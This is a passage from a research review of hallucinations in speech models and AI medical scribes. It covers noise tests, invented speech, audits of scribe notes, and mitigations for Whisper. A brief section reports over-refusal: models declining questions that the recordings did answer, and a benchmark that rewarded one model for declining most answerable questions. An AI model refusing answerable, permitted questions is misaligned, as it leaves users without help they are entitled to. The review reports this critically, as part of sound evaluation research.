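Some of the same researchers later tested English. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used spoken commands for home assistants and added babble, as Billa had. They trained two 7B systems, a direct-audio model and a cascade, on the same written examples. The direct-audio model and the cascade's language model identified the type of request almost equally well when given the correct text of one set of commands (91.6% and 91.2%). The two systems scored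 86.0% and 82.0% on clean speech, and 33.3% and 26.1% with babble as strong as the speech. The difference here does seem to come from how the systems handle sound.

| | Billa's noise test | Jung and Choi | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Korean | English |
| Spoken material | Text to classify, or a question | A question about a written passage | A short command |
| Noise | Babble | Assorted noises | Babble |
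| Direct-audio models | Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni, two sizes |
| Usually better in strong noise | Cascade | Direct audio | Direct audio |

Neither the language nor the type of noise explains the conflict, since Choi and colleagues found that direct-audio models also did better than cascades on English speech with babble noise. The kind of task probably explains part of it. A transcribed news item is still clearly about sport when the recogniser gets a few words wrong, but one wrong syllable can change the meaning of a short Korean question. That explains why Billa's cascade lost so little, but not why the direct-audio models lost more on the same recordings. The most likely remaining reason is the choice of models, because Billa did not test Qwen2.5-Omni. Running it on Billa's recordings would show whether this is right.

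Direct audio was also less dependable for exact details. In one case, Whisper correctly transcribed a request for rap music, while the direct-audio model asked for rock. But in another, Whisper turned "Heat down" into "Feet down" and the cascade produced a command to deactivate "feet", while the direct-audio model got the command right. If these systems had explained their outputs, either could have cited a word that nobody said. None of these noise experiments included unanswerable questions, so they show which system recovers more from a poor recording but don't test whether either can detect that a recording holds no answer.

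### Direct-audio models and speech that isn't there

Early direct-audio models could invent sounds when given silence. In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) replaced recordings with silence and asked models to describe the audio. One reply mentioned "the sound of a car door closing nearby". Kuan and Lee don't report how often this happened, and the models they tested, such as Gemini 1.5, are now old.

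Some newer models still invent speech. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for describing audio, includes many models' replies to two clips without discernible speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Flash reported no speech in either clip. However, the later Gemini 3 Flash described a man counting "uno, dos, tres" in Spanish, and Gemini 3 Pro described an "urgent and hushed tone" in one clip. Two clips are too few to rank the models, and the prompt implied that there was speech by asking for a description of its content.

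Audio Flamingo 3 described a woman saying "Thank you" in a neutral tone. That reply contains both kinds of false evidence from the heating call: invented words and an invented voice. "Thank you" is also the phrase Whisper hallucinates most often, and Audio Flamingo 3 uses an encoder derived from Whisper's. The phrase could have come from the encoder or from the model's training data.

*HalluAudio* has 192 questions about recordings without intelligible speech, and ten of the eleven models in its speech results gave the expected response at most 8.4% of the time. Their true performance may be somewhat better, because *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) had people review 1,000 responses to *HalluAudio* questions, and they found far fewer hallucinations than the automatic scoring did. That scoring can penalise a model for admitting uncertainty or correcting a false assumption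 in the question. *HalluAudio* also found that some of the same models refused too readily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, often declined questions that the recordings did answer.

Soi and colleagues wrote 12,000 deliberately misleading questions for their own benchmark. Some assumed something false about the recording, such as asking how many times a cat meows when the only sound is a doorbell. Others asked for facts not in the recording, such as which microphone somebody had used. A language model judged whether each response contained unsupported claims, following rules the researchers had refined against human judgments.

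Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, made unsupported claims in 36.5% of its responses overall, with rates of 54.4% for music, 40.4% for other sounds and 14.7% for speech. For questions with a false assumption about what somebody said, its rate was 9.5%, compared with 37.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 63.9% for MiMo-Audio. This is encouraging for questions about words, but it is weak evidence about vocal cues, because the judge had no access to the sound and, for speech, its only description of the recording was a transcript.

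Soi and colleagues also tried to make models rely more on the audio. One method, audio-aware decoding, computes the score of each possible next token twice, once with the recording and once without it, and combines them:

adjusted score = γ × score with audio − δ × score without audio

The numbers γ and δ set the weight of each part. A token loses some of its score if the model would favour it without the audio. On speech, the method reduced unsupported claims from 33.1% to 20.6% for Kimi-Audio and from 27.7% to 22.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. But Qwen2.5-Omni's rate for other sounds rose from 33.0% to 40.3%. A cascade could use the same method by comparing scores with and without the transcript. That might discourage guesses from general knowledge, but it would also favour any words that the recogniser invented.

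*MISHAP-Bench* gives full credit for admitting uncertainty, even when a question has an answer. For example, a model can decline to give the date of the atomic attack that followed Hiroshima without penalty. Qwen2.5-Omni declined about three quarters of the factual questions about speech and everyday sounds, which helped keep its rate of unsupported claims low. A model that declined every question would do even better, so a benchmark of this kind also needs answerable questions, as in the experiment by Nesterenko and colleagues.

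## What has been found in medical notes and other documents drafted from recordings?

Programs that draft medical notes from recorded consultations sometimes add symptoms, drugs and examinations that were not part of the consultation. Researchers have shown this in controlled tests and in an audit of commercial products, and doctors and patients describe similar mistakes in real use. It is much less certain how often this happens, because the count depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In most studies, researchers also can't tell whether the recogniser or the language model made a given mistake.

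These programs, known as AI scribes, are usually cascades. The symptoms and examination findings in a medical note serve as reasons for the diagnosis and treatment, so an invented symptom can be a hallucinated justification even though nobody asked the software for an explanation.

### The same consultations with added noise

Jiang and colleagues tested the full pipeline from recording to finished note on 272 simulated consultations in English, lasting about 52 hours in total. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the recordings, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned each transcript into a structured note with an urgency rating. The researchers then added background sound to the same recordings and reran the pipeline with the same models, instructions and settings, so differences between each pair of notes should come from the added sound.

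Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each note with a list of facts that doctors had checked, and scored the note from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe and meant the note had at least one serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning sign.

| Added sound | Strength of the speech relative to the added sound | Inserted words, as a share of words spoken | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
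| None | – | 2.99% | 13.6% |
| Room noise | 32 times (15 decibels) | 2.48% | 27.2% |
| Room noise | 10 times (10 decibels) | 2.30% | 25.7% |
| Room noise | 3 times (5 decibels) | 2.31% | 40.4% |
| Other voices | 32 times | 4.74% | 66.9% |
| Other voices | 10 times | 8.29% | 78.7% |
| Other voices | 3 times | 14.55% | 91.5% |

The mildest room noise raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%. At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that adds about 12 errors to the roughly 285 already in an average consultation. But the number of unsafe notes doubled, from 37 to 74.

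Invented words probably don't explain much of this increase, because the share of inserted words fell when the researchers added room noise. That share is an average, so it could still include a few invented sentences, but most of Jiang and colleagues' examples are lost or misheard words. When one patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", Whisper dropped "don't" and the note recorded the rash. In another consultation, "3 or 4 flights of stairs" became "three or four steps", which turns mild breathlessness into a severe limitation.

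The urgency rating stayed the same for 93.0% of consultations under mild room noise, but the evidence recorded to support the ratings became less reliable. Someone who compared only the final ratings would have concluded that the noise did little harm.

GPT-5.2 rated 27.2% of the notes unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with a separate count in which mild room noise added at least one false safety-critical warning to 44.1% of them. Under its scoring rules, a safety-critical hallucination gets the lowest score, so GPT-5.2 should have rated at least 44.1% of the notes unsafe. Either the separate count included harmless differences in wording or GPT-5.2 overlooked some false warnings. Jiang and colleagues had doctors check the list of facts but don't report having them check GPT-5.2's scores. The doubling is still informative because GPT-5.2 scored both sets of notes, but the exact percentages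 are less certain.

The test also does not show which model caused the 37 unsafe notes from the clean recordings. Whisper made many mistakes on those recordings too, and the researchers did not have Qwen write notes from the human transcripts to see how many would be unsafe without Whisper's errors.

### One invented sentence, from recording to note

Jiang and colleagues give one example of apparent invention. A patient said, "I've had this dull ache in my right ankle". In the noisy version, Whisper transcribed the end of that sentence and then continued with "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin."

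Doctors ask such questions and patients list their drugs, so a language model that reads this transcript has no basis for rejecting either sentence. It can add metformin, a diabetes drug, to the medication list, and the next doctor to open the record may conclude that the patient has diabetes. Blood in the stool is a possible sign of cancer, so mentioning it in the note may also lead to urgent tests. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect in general terms, as unsupported symptoms and drugs that can make a case look more serious, but they don't print the resulting note.

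They prompted Qwen to support safety-critical claims, such as allergies, with exact quotations from the transcript. That rule would not exclude the metformin, because the transcript contains the words "I take Metformin". Like the customer's thanks in the heating call, the claim is supported by the transcript but not by the recording.

The researchers don't say which kind of noise produced this example. If they added voices, one of those voices could have spoken the words, but that seems unlikely because the added speech came from a general collection rather than from other consultations. Whisper might also have moved a question and answer from elsewhere in the same consultation. Someone would have to listen to the recording to tell whether either happened.

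### Voices that really are in the recording

Voices from outside the consultation harmed the notes far more than room noise did. Even at the mildest level, they raised the share of unsafe notes to 66.9%, and the share of inserted words rose as the voices got louder. Whisper probably transcribed many of those words from the other voices rather than inventing them.

Attributing words to the wrong speaker needs a different name and remedy from inventing words. Suppose the other person in the heating customer's room says "it's still freezing in here", and the cascade reports that the customer complained of the cold. The claim would pass a simple word search of the transcript and the recording, because the words are in both, but it is false because the customer did not say them. Software that separated the speakers correctly might prevent this error, but removing invented words from transcripts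 would not.

Mistakes about who said what, or about whom, also occur without background noise. In one consultation in the audit described next, a scribe recorded that the patient's mother had breast cancer, when the speaker had been describing the patient's maternal grandmother.

### An audit of three commercial products

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes.

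Fox and colleagues used language models to find the mistakes in the notes. Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, eleven of them for a particular type of error. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every remaining error by comparing the note with the transcript, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Given the number of consultations, the margin of error runs from 27.0% to 35.6%.

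The 618 findings include many duplicates, because several passes often reported the same mistake. The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

The 31.3% includes more than invented content. Additions, meaning content with no basis in the consultation, made up 29.3% of the findings. Another 33.5% were wrong details, such as an altered dose, and 23.1% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or did not fit the scheme.

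The clearest additions were physical examinations recorded for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. Scribes B and C made this kind of mistake in ten consultations between them. Fox and colleagues don't give a rate, because their collection has no reliable label for telephone consultations.

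The scribes based these examinations on what patients had said about their own symptoms, but presented it as what a clinician had observed. A search for "rash" would find the word in both the transcript and the recording, even though no clinician had observed one. A doctor reading the note later would probably give an observed rash more weight than one a patient described over the telephone.

Other additions filled gaps in the recordings. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. It also described a man who had given his name as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. When a patient said a pain had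 started "yesterday", Scribe C gave an exact date in August 2026, apparently the day before the researchers played the recording.

These scribes wrote something specific where they should have left a blank, just as the question-answering systems gave answers when the recording contained none. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes did leave a blank, so their examples don't show which response is more common.

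Some of these gaps would be rarer in a clinic, where the software may have access to the patient's name, sex and appointment date. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%. All the consultations were in English, came from general practice or outpatient care, and involved no real patients. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that consultations in India often last about two minutes, mix several languages and include relatives who speak for the patient. They also note that there is no large public collection of real recordings for testing scribes there.

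### Which model made the mistake?

The audit gives better evidence about the language model than about the recogniser. Fox and colleagues compared the notes with existing transcripts of the consultations and did not listen to the audio. They also gave Scribe A the transcripts instead of audio, so speech recognition can't have caused its mistakes.

Scribe A still had confirmed errors in 60 of its 282 notes (21.3%). In 53 of its 128 findings, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud, probably because of the product's note format. Scribe A also added false information. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately corrected this with "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied" in the note. The words "thumb spica" are in both the recording and the transcript, and the language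 model apparently ignored the correction.

Scribes B and C, which worked from the recordings, had confirmed errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes, about twice Scribe A's rate. Speech recognition may not explain the difference, because the products also differ in their language models, instructions and note formats. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products. A fairer test would run one product on the audio and then on the transcripts of the same consultations.

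For single mistakes, the content often suggests which model was responsible:

| In the consultation | In the note | The scribe received | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician proposed a thumb spica and withdrew it | "Thumb spica applied" | Transcript (A) | Language model, since no recogniser was involved |
| A telephone call without an examination | Examination findings about a rash | Audio (C) | Almost certainly the language model |
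| Somebody still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) | ECG performed in the clinic that day | Audio (C) | Probably the language model |
| Cetraben, a skin cream | Cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet | Audio (C) | Probably the recogniser, because the names sound similar |
| An inaudible name | "Gemzar" | Audio (C) | Probably the recogniser, and the language model kept the result |
| Ibuprofen | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug | Audio (C) | Unclear |
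| An inaudible answer about allergies | Allergy to aspirin | Audio (B) | Unclear |

The last row shows the disadvantage of checking notes against transcripts alone. The person who transcribed the consultation could not make out the answer, but Scribe B's recogniser might have picked up more of it. More likely, Whisper or a similar model turned an indistinct sound into a word, or the language model supplied an answer because a question about allergies usually has one. To find out which happened, somebody would need both the recording and Scribe B's own transcript.

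The audit is therefore strong evidence that language models add false content to notes even when the transcript is good, but it provides little evidence about how often invented words in a transcript reach the note.

### How the reviewing instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on their method. They drew 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review these errors again using the same notes and transcripts but a different instruction.

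Under the original instruction, the model had to refute a proposed error if refuting it was at all defensible. A proposed error did not count if it was a reasonable inference, a normal way of writing notes or clinically unimportant, and the instruction ended with "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." Under the new instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

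| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient towards the proposed errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the number of confirmed errors from 121 to 1,023. Claude changed 902 verdicts from rejected to confirmed and none from confirmed to rejected. The 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of the errors that Claude had proposed, so neither measures how often the scribes make mistakes. The last column is closer to what a hospital would want to know, and it ranges from about a quarter of the notes to nearly all of them.

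When text was under the wrong heading, the panel with the strict instruction confirmed 4.3% of the errors, and Claude with the lenient instruction confirmed 88.5%. A strict reviewer can call the mistake unimportant because a symptom listed under "plan" is still in the note, but most people would want it moved.

Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude did, so the headline figure of 31.3% is close to what GPT-5.5 alone would have produced.

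Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors. The other, who was not involved in the study, agreed with all 12 that they saw. This suggests that most of the confirmed errors are real. But the clinicians also saw 13 errors that the panel had rated important yet rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine. Either the panel was too strict, or the clinicians tended to agree with anything presented to them as a possible error, or both. The figure of 31.3% is therefore probably a low estimate of the share of notes that a doctor would want to correct.

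A strict instruction also changes which mistakes seem most common. Across the whole audit, the panel confirmed 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can identify an invented fact by checking the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact was important enough to include. In earlier audits with human reviewers, which Fox and colleagues summarize, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Added content made up 4% to 11% in the three cases with a separate figure for it. Inventions may therefore be a smaller part of the problem than this audit suggests, though they are harder for a doctor to excuse.

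Reviewers also have to decide how much inference a note may contain. Researchers at one vendor, cited by Fox and colleagues, found that the share of notes flagged for hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. If a patient describes wheezing at night and takes an inhaler, writing "asthma" in the note goes beyond the recording but may be what the doctor would have written. However, reviewers who accept such inferences could also accept an examination that isn't in the recording because they assume it must have happened.

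According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires health organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate. But two suppliers could report very different rates for equally good products because they gave their reviewers different instructions. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but they published their instructions and findings for others to test.

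The audit does not compare AI notes with notes that doctors write themselves. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study, which reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same consultations. The 20% may be misleading, because a doctor can legitimately write down something they saw but did not mention aloud, such as a limp. That explanation does not apply to AI scribes that receive only audio.

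### An official test in Ontario

Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which AI scribes from 20 approved suppliers processed simulated conversations between doctors and patients (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, 2026). According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 added treatment steps that nobody had mentioned, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

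The conversations were simulated, so the testers knew what the speakers had said and could easily identify mistakes. But Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that there were only two conversations. The results show that products from many suppliers make these mistakes, though not how often, because "nine of 20" is a share of products, not of notes. If a product made such a mistake in one consultation out of ten, and the mistakes were independent, it would have a 19% chance of making at least one mistake over two consultations and a 65% chance over ten.

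The two kinds of mistake also probably have different origins. A blood test that nobody mentioned seems to come from the language model, which adds what a treatment plan usually contains. A wrong drug could come from either the transcription model or the language model.

### What doctors and patients report

Public concern about invented text in medical records goes back at least to October 2024, when the Associated Press published an investigation by Burke and Schellmann. They reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla. The software deleted the original audio, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the note could not go back and listen. Most evidence from real clinics cannot be checked against recordings either, because it consists of what people remember.

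*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments from doctors in a large American hospital system. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used a scribe from the company Abridge in 50,123 consultations. They could comment on each note and did so for 467 notes (0.93%).

Dai and colleagues removed comments unrelated to safety and grouped the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned drugs, including wrong names, doses and instructions. Others described conditions the patient did not have and plans nobody had discussed. Another 37 comments concerned statements attributed to the wrong person or confusion about who was in the room.

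The researchers also read 428 responses to a survey of doctors who used scribes from several companies. Some doctors praised the accuracy of the notes, but others reported invented diagnoses, symptoms and physical examination findings. These reports suggest that scribes invent examination findings with real patients, as well as with the actors in the audit by Fox and colleagues.

Neither set of comments can provide an error rate. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comment, and one of them left 151. Doctors who corrected a note without commenting, or who overlooked a mistake, do not appear in the data. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as signals of a problem rather than a measure of its size. They did not compare the comments with the recordings, so an "invented" condition could be one that the patient mentioned and the doctor forgot.

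Patients sometimes find mistakes that their doctors have missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), by Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients in England, draws on 44 accounts from people who chose to describe their experience of AI scribes. One patient, who was also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Healthwatch England warns that such mistakes may stay in the record if the patient does not notice them, and says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do.

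Patients can only look for an AI scribe's mistakes if they know one was used. Healthwatch England commissioned a survey of 4,039 adults, of whom 2,795 had had an appointment in the previous year. Nearly 90% of those 2,795 were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of their doctors probably did not use one, but others may have used one without mentioning it.

The press reported further cases from the same organisation in August 2026. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which relies on a report in the *Guardian*, describes a patient whose summary mentioned demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe had dropped the word "null" from the test result, which had said "null demyelination". Another note said that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant, although the doctor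 had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

The Next Web concludes that people in these cases were misled by real sentences that the software got slightly wrong, not by hallucinated facts. That fits the missing "null" but not the Prozac instruction, which the doctor never gave, if the account is accurate. The scribe may have mistaken another drug name for Prozac, or the language model may have taken Prozac from an older record and added an instruction to continue it. No recording has been published to show which happened.

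The evidence is weaker for an even more striking story. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) repeats a *Health Service Journal* report of a case from the British Institute of Radiology, in which the recording of a consultation cut out midway and the scribe invented the rest. A language model could certainly do this, since it might complete the consultation in the way such consultations usually end. But the story reached Healthwatch through two other organisations, and it gives no details of the product or the note. It is better treated as a reason to test scribes on interrupted recordings, which would be easy, than as proof of how they behave.

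### Police reports and meetings

Police forces and companies also use software that drafts documents from recordings, but audits comparable to the medical ones are hard to find. Burke and Schellmann's findings on public meetings concern only the transcripts, so they don't show how many of the transcripts' inventions a language model would include in a summary.

In the winter of 2025–26, police in Heber City, Utah, tested software that drafts reports from body-camera audio. One draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The department told the local television station FOX 13 that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

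The recogniser may have worked correctly here, although people often call the error a hallucination. The film's dialogue was in the recording, and the language model appears to have treated it as part of the event that the officer attended. A scribe makes the same kind of mistake when it attributes a voice from the waiting room to the patient. Searching the recording for the quoted words would not reveal that the report is false, because the recording contains them.

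The officer noticed the mistake because the report described something impossible, a person turning into a frog. Background audio from a television drama in which somebody says "he's got a knife" would be much more dangerous, because the resulting sentence would look normal in a police report.

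## How can invented words be caught before they reach the language model?

Developers can remove silence and noise before Whisper runs, change how Whisper works, or check the transcript afterwards. The best of these methods prevent most of the text that Whisper invents when nobody is speaking, but no method yet reliably catches words it invents during speech. The experiments so far compare transcripts with recordings, so they don't show whether a language model would give fewer false reasons when working from the cleaner transcripts.

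### Removing audio without speech

A voice activity detector (VAD) is a small model that estimates the probability that each short slice of audio, often about 32 milliseconds long, contains speech. The software deletes slices that score below a threshold and sends the rest to Whisper. In the heating call, a VAD might delete the sigh, which would leave Whisper less sound to wrongly transcribe as thanks. It would probably keep the voice of the other person in the room, because that is speech too.

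Filtering works well when the speech is clear and the noise is separate from it. In another test by Barański and colleagues, on spoken clips with added sounds, 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts contained a loop or a familiar invented phrase. Removing the non-speech with Silero, a popular VAD, cut that share to 0.2% and lowered WER from 104.8% to 8.0%. WebRTC, another VAD, cut the share only to 12.5%.

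Noise on its own is harder to filter. *Calm-Whisper* cites an accuracy of 61% for the voice activity detector Silero on clips of everyday sounds, so up to about 40% of such clips might still reach Whisper. Detectors also disagree. In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), three of them estimated that speech made up 8.5%, 12.9% and 20.0% of the same home recordings. Whisper still wrote words in 94.9% of the 138 stretches where all three found no speech, and filtering with any one of them would have prevented that text.

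A VAD can also delete words that people really said. Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation software company, ran Whisper large-v3 on whispered English with and without a VAD that deletes audio. They used 16 messages whispered by one person, then a public collection with 107 speakers.

| Audio that Whisper received | WER, one whispering speaker | WER, 107 whispering speakers | Clips without speech that produced text |
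|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10.1% | 11.5% | 6 of 10 |
| Only what Silero classified as speech | 51.4% | 38.3% | 0 of 10 |
| Only what TEN, another VAD, classified as speech | 10.7% | 14.4% | 2 of 10 |

Most of the errors with Silero were missing words. Even with its threshold lowered to 0.2, the word error rate for the single speaker was 41.1%. TEN did better because it classified 79% of the whispered slices as speech, compared with 37% for Silero, but it also let through more background talk.

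Few customers whisper on the telephone, and Silero did no harm to normal speech recorded in a quiet room. In *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026), with slightly adjusted settings, it covered about 98.8% of the words in a collection of ordinary telephone conversations. At that rate, it would still miss about 18 words in a 1,500-word call, and a few missing words can change the meaning of the evidence. If the heating customer says "the heating works again" clearly and then mutters "in one room", and the VAD deletes the mutter, the language model will quote the customer accurately but give a false impression.

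### Whisper's own warning signs

OpenAI's software computes three values that can warn of bad text:

| Signal | How the software computes it | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| No-speech probability | The probability of the "no speech" marker before the first word | Windows without speech |
| Average log-probability | The mean of the logarithms of the written tokens' probabilities | Text that Whisper was unsure about |
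| Compression ratio | The size of the text divided by its size after compression | Loops, because repeated text compresses very well |

If the text looks unreliable, the software can transcribe the window again with more randomness. By default, it discards the text as non-speech only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability below about 37%.

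An invented phrase can easily pass this test. Suppose Whisper gives the four words of "Thank you so much" probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95:

average log-probability = (ln 0.30 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.90 + ln 0.95) ÷ 4 = −0.35

That is well above −1.0. In the heating call, the window also contains six real words. If each had a probability of 0.97, the average for all ten words would rise to −0.16. The no-speech probability would likely be low, because the window contains speech.

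The default test also performs badly on recordings of noise. Aparin and colleagues ran large-v3 on 26,963 clips from non-speech collections, and the test accepted 86.88% as speech. Some clips contained voices or music, but the rate was still 73.6% on a subset from which the researchers had removed such sounds.

Developers can make the test stricter by lowering the no-speech limit. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 with Whisper medium more than halved the rate of invented text on non-speech clips. The share of audiobook clips that Whisper wrongly rejected rose only from 0.14% to 0.80%. With large-v3, lowering the limit to 0.5 barely helped.

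According to Zolkepli, vLLM has no threshold for any of the three signals, so companies that run Whisper on it have to build these checks themselves.

### Changing Whisper's internal values

Researchers have also tried to make Whisper produce less text from noise by changing its internal values while it runs. This requires direct access to the model but no retraining.

Aparin and colleagues intervened in the encoder. They divided non-speech clips into those that passed Whisper's test and those that it rejected, and averaged the encoder's values for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in which to push the values for every new recording, a technique called steering:

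new values = old values + α × (average for rejected clips − average for passed clips)

The number α sets the strength of the push. For large-v3, this simple version only slightly reduced the share of non-speech clips that passed, from 86.88% to 82.37%.

A more selective version worked much better. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the encoder's values as 10,240 features, only 50 of which are active at a time. Changing only the ten features most closely associated with hallucination, in two of the encoder's layers, lowered the rate to 27.33%.

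This made transcripts of real speech much less accurate. WER on clean English audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and the share of wrong characters in two Chinese collections rose from about 10% to 60% and 66%. Aparin and colleagues think the Chinese results suffered because the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. Steering only the last layer gave nearly the same reduction, to 29.03%, with an English WER of 2.38%, but around 40% of Chinese characters were still wrong.

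Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed the decoder's internal values. They identified the few directions in which these values differed most between noise clips that led to invented text and noise clips that did not. Their software removes the part of the values that lies in those directions, a step called projection. In two dimensions, if the unwanted direction were east, a point three steps east and four steps north would move to four steps north. Projection raises the no-speech probability on noise, so Whisper's ordinary test rejects more of the invented text.

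They tried this on every recording, and also in a "gated" form that acts only when Whisper's first pass gives a no-speech probability of at least 5%. They compared both with a VAD:

| Method, with large-v3 | Invented text on non-speech clips, average of three collections | WER on clean audiobooks | Real audiobook clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Whisper | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Projection on every recording | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |
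| Gated projection | 4.09% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| VAD in the WhisperX software | 5.24% | 2.67% | 0% |

The researchers favour gated projection because it doesn't need a second model. But the VAD looks better on these figures, since it allowed only slightly more invented text and rejected no real speech. The comparison may overstate how well the VAD works, because audiobook readers speak clearly and do not whisper.

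Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and marking them for retranscription or human review. In a cascade, this would work better than deleting them, because a reviewer could still recover a quiet remark.

### Training Whisper to write nothing

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) changes Whisper permanently. The obvious examples are recordings of noise paired with empty transcripts.

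*Calm-Whisper* shows the danger of this approach. When its developers fine-tuned the whole decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio, the share of city-sound clips that produced text fell from 99.97% to 0.01%. But word error rate (WER) on audiobooks rose to 100%, which suggests that the model had stopped transcribing speech. The developers then trained only three of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer. (Attention heads select which earlier information the decoder uses.) With this change, the share of city-sound clips that produced text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while WER on clean audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

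Zolkepli argues that training on noise alone teaches a model to write less, without teaching it to distinguish silence from speech. One example is a version of Whisper turbo that other developers fine-tuned for Malay, partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds. But when the audio actually contained a spoken phrase that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", it transcribed the phrase only 41.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for ordinary turbo.

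Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both cases. The starting point was a collection of 40,891 phrases that recognisers had invented, in 100 languages. Speech synthesisers read out the phrases that occurred at least twice. Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 on noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, together with the spoken phrases and their correct transcripts. The best model compares with the original as follows:

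| Measure | Original large-v3 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Room-tone clips with invented words | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Real recordings without a voice, with invented words | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| WER on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, average over 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The first row represents a fall from 26 clips to one. The second row is a harder test and shows that the problem is far from solved. Its starting rate is so high because Zolkepli found most of those recordings by looking for places where large-v3 wrote words when there was no speech. The last row shows a drawback that would not appear in an English-only test.

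Zolkepli tested whether the spoken phrases helped by training 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included those phrases. The models trained with the phrases invented words for fewer of the recordings without a voice in 31 pairs, and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. In the pair that contains the best model, though, the model trained without them invented words for only 15.0% of the recordings without a voice, but it also recovered only 51.1% of the spoken phrases.

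This is good evidence that a model needs to learn from speech as well as noise, but weaker evidence that it needs these particular phrases, because leaving them out also raised the share of training examples with an empty transcript from 47% to 77%. Zolkepli considers this change part of how the method works. Replacing the phrases with the same amount of ordinary speech would show whether their wording matters. The test phrases were also synthetic, so the model may have become better at recognising artificial voices.

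### Deleting known phrases

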